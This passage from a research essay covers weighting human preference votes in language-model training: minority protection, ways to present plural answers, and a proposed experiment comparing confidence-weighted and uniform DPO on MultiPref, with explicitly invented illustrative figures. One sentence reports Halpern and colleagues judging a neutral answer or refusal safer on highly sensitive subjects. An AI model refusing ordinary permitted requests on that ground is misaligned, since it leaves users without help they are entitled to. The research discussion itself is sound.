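Protecting the worst-off group can also give a small group a lot of power. If 80% of people want cautious answers, 20% want blunt ones, and each group values only the share of answers in its own style, the worst-off group does best when each style makes up half the answers. Average satisfaction is then 50%, compared with 80% if every answer is cautious. This even split would be the same if the smaller group made up 1% of users or consisted of careless annotators. Developers therefore have to decide which disagreements deserve protection,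 and they could make that decision explicit by setting a minimum group size or a limit on the majority's loss.

Finally, a model has to give some answer to each prompt. Halpern and colleagues describe three ways to use several language models: combine their answers or show them side by side, let the user choose a perspective, or pick a model at random in proportion to its weight. Showing several answers suits advice on a disputed question. Random choice suits creative writing but not medical questions, because two people with the same symptoms could get contradictory advice. On highly sensitive subjects, Halpern and colleagues consider a neutral answer or a refusal safer than reproducing the population's opinions.

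### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compares confidence weighting with equal weighting on the same contested pairs. The following proposal would do so. MultiPref is a suitable source of training data because it has four votes on each pair and identifiers for its 227 annotators. Every version would start from the same model and use all the same pairs:

| Version | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
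| Uniform | Majority winner | Equal |
| Agreement | Majority winner | Winner's lead in the vote |
| Margin | Majority winner | Lead predicted by a reward model |
| Soft label | Vote share | Equal |
| Two shuffled controls | Majority winner | Agreement or margin weights, randomly reassigned |

The shuffled controls show whether a gain comes from favouring particular pairs or from unequal weights alone. Weights should average 1 in every version so that none trains with smaller steps. Where votes are tied, all versions with majority labels should use the same randomly chosen winner. The reward model should be trained on separate data. At least five runs per version, measured at several points in training, would show whether differences between versions exceed ordinary variation. Testing a second value of β would show how much the results depend on preference collapse.

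The test data needs more votes per pair than the training data. Three sets of 200 pairs could cover prompts on which people agree, contested prompts and factual questions. With 40 votes per pair, the estimated share of people preferring one response would have a standard error of about 8 percentage points when opinion is evenly split. The test would need 24,000 votes in total, slightly fewer than the number of ratings Ali and colleagues collected. Asking some annotators twice and letting them abstain would help separate lasting disagreement from guesswork. For factual questions, experts with sources should decide which answer is correct, so that a popular misconception counts as an error.

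Some test pairs should also have responses of equal length, and others should have responses that differ in only one feature, such as length or flattery. People who did not label the training data should judge the trained models' responses, and the results should be reported for each group of annotators. A reward model could do some of the judging if it was not used to choose the weights or trained on the same labels.

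Suppose the feature is length, and the researchers measure how often people and models prefer the longer of two otherwise equal responses. These invented figures show how to read the results:

| Finding | Annotators | Uniform version | Weighted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions inherit the bias | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weighting introduces a bias | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Weighting amplifies a bias | 60% | 60% | 75% |
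| Preference training amplifies it, weighting does not | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Weighting reduces the bias | 60% | 60% | 55% |

For these comparisons, the annotators who label the training data should also judge a sample of the matched pairs. Otherwise, a difference between two groups of people could look like amplification.

On contested prompts, the test would mainly measure how closely each version's predicted preferences match the vote shares. Weighting entrenches the majority if it makes the model underestimate the minority's share by more than uniform or shuffled weights do. The people who were outvoted should also compare the models' answers. If they prefer the uniform version while the majority prefers the weighted one, an average win rate would hide the harm. If weighting helps on agreed and factual prompts but hurts on contested ones, developers could leave the contested ones unweighted.

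Researchers would need about 1,600 independent judgments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points in a rate near 50%. Using the same prompts for all versions should reduce that number.

The closest studies each lack part of this design. Ali and colleagues did not test confidence weights or match the amount of data, Gooding and Mansoor used summaries with few value conflicts, and Lin and colleagues had no separate results for contested pairs.

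A cheaper pilot could use Ferrara and colleagues' simulated annotators, whose biases and dissenting class are known exactly. Plain DPO already chose the favoured names at least 96% of the time, so the pilot would need a weaker planted bias or a larger β to show whether confidence weights add to the effect.
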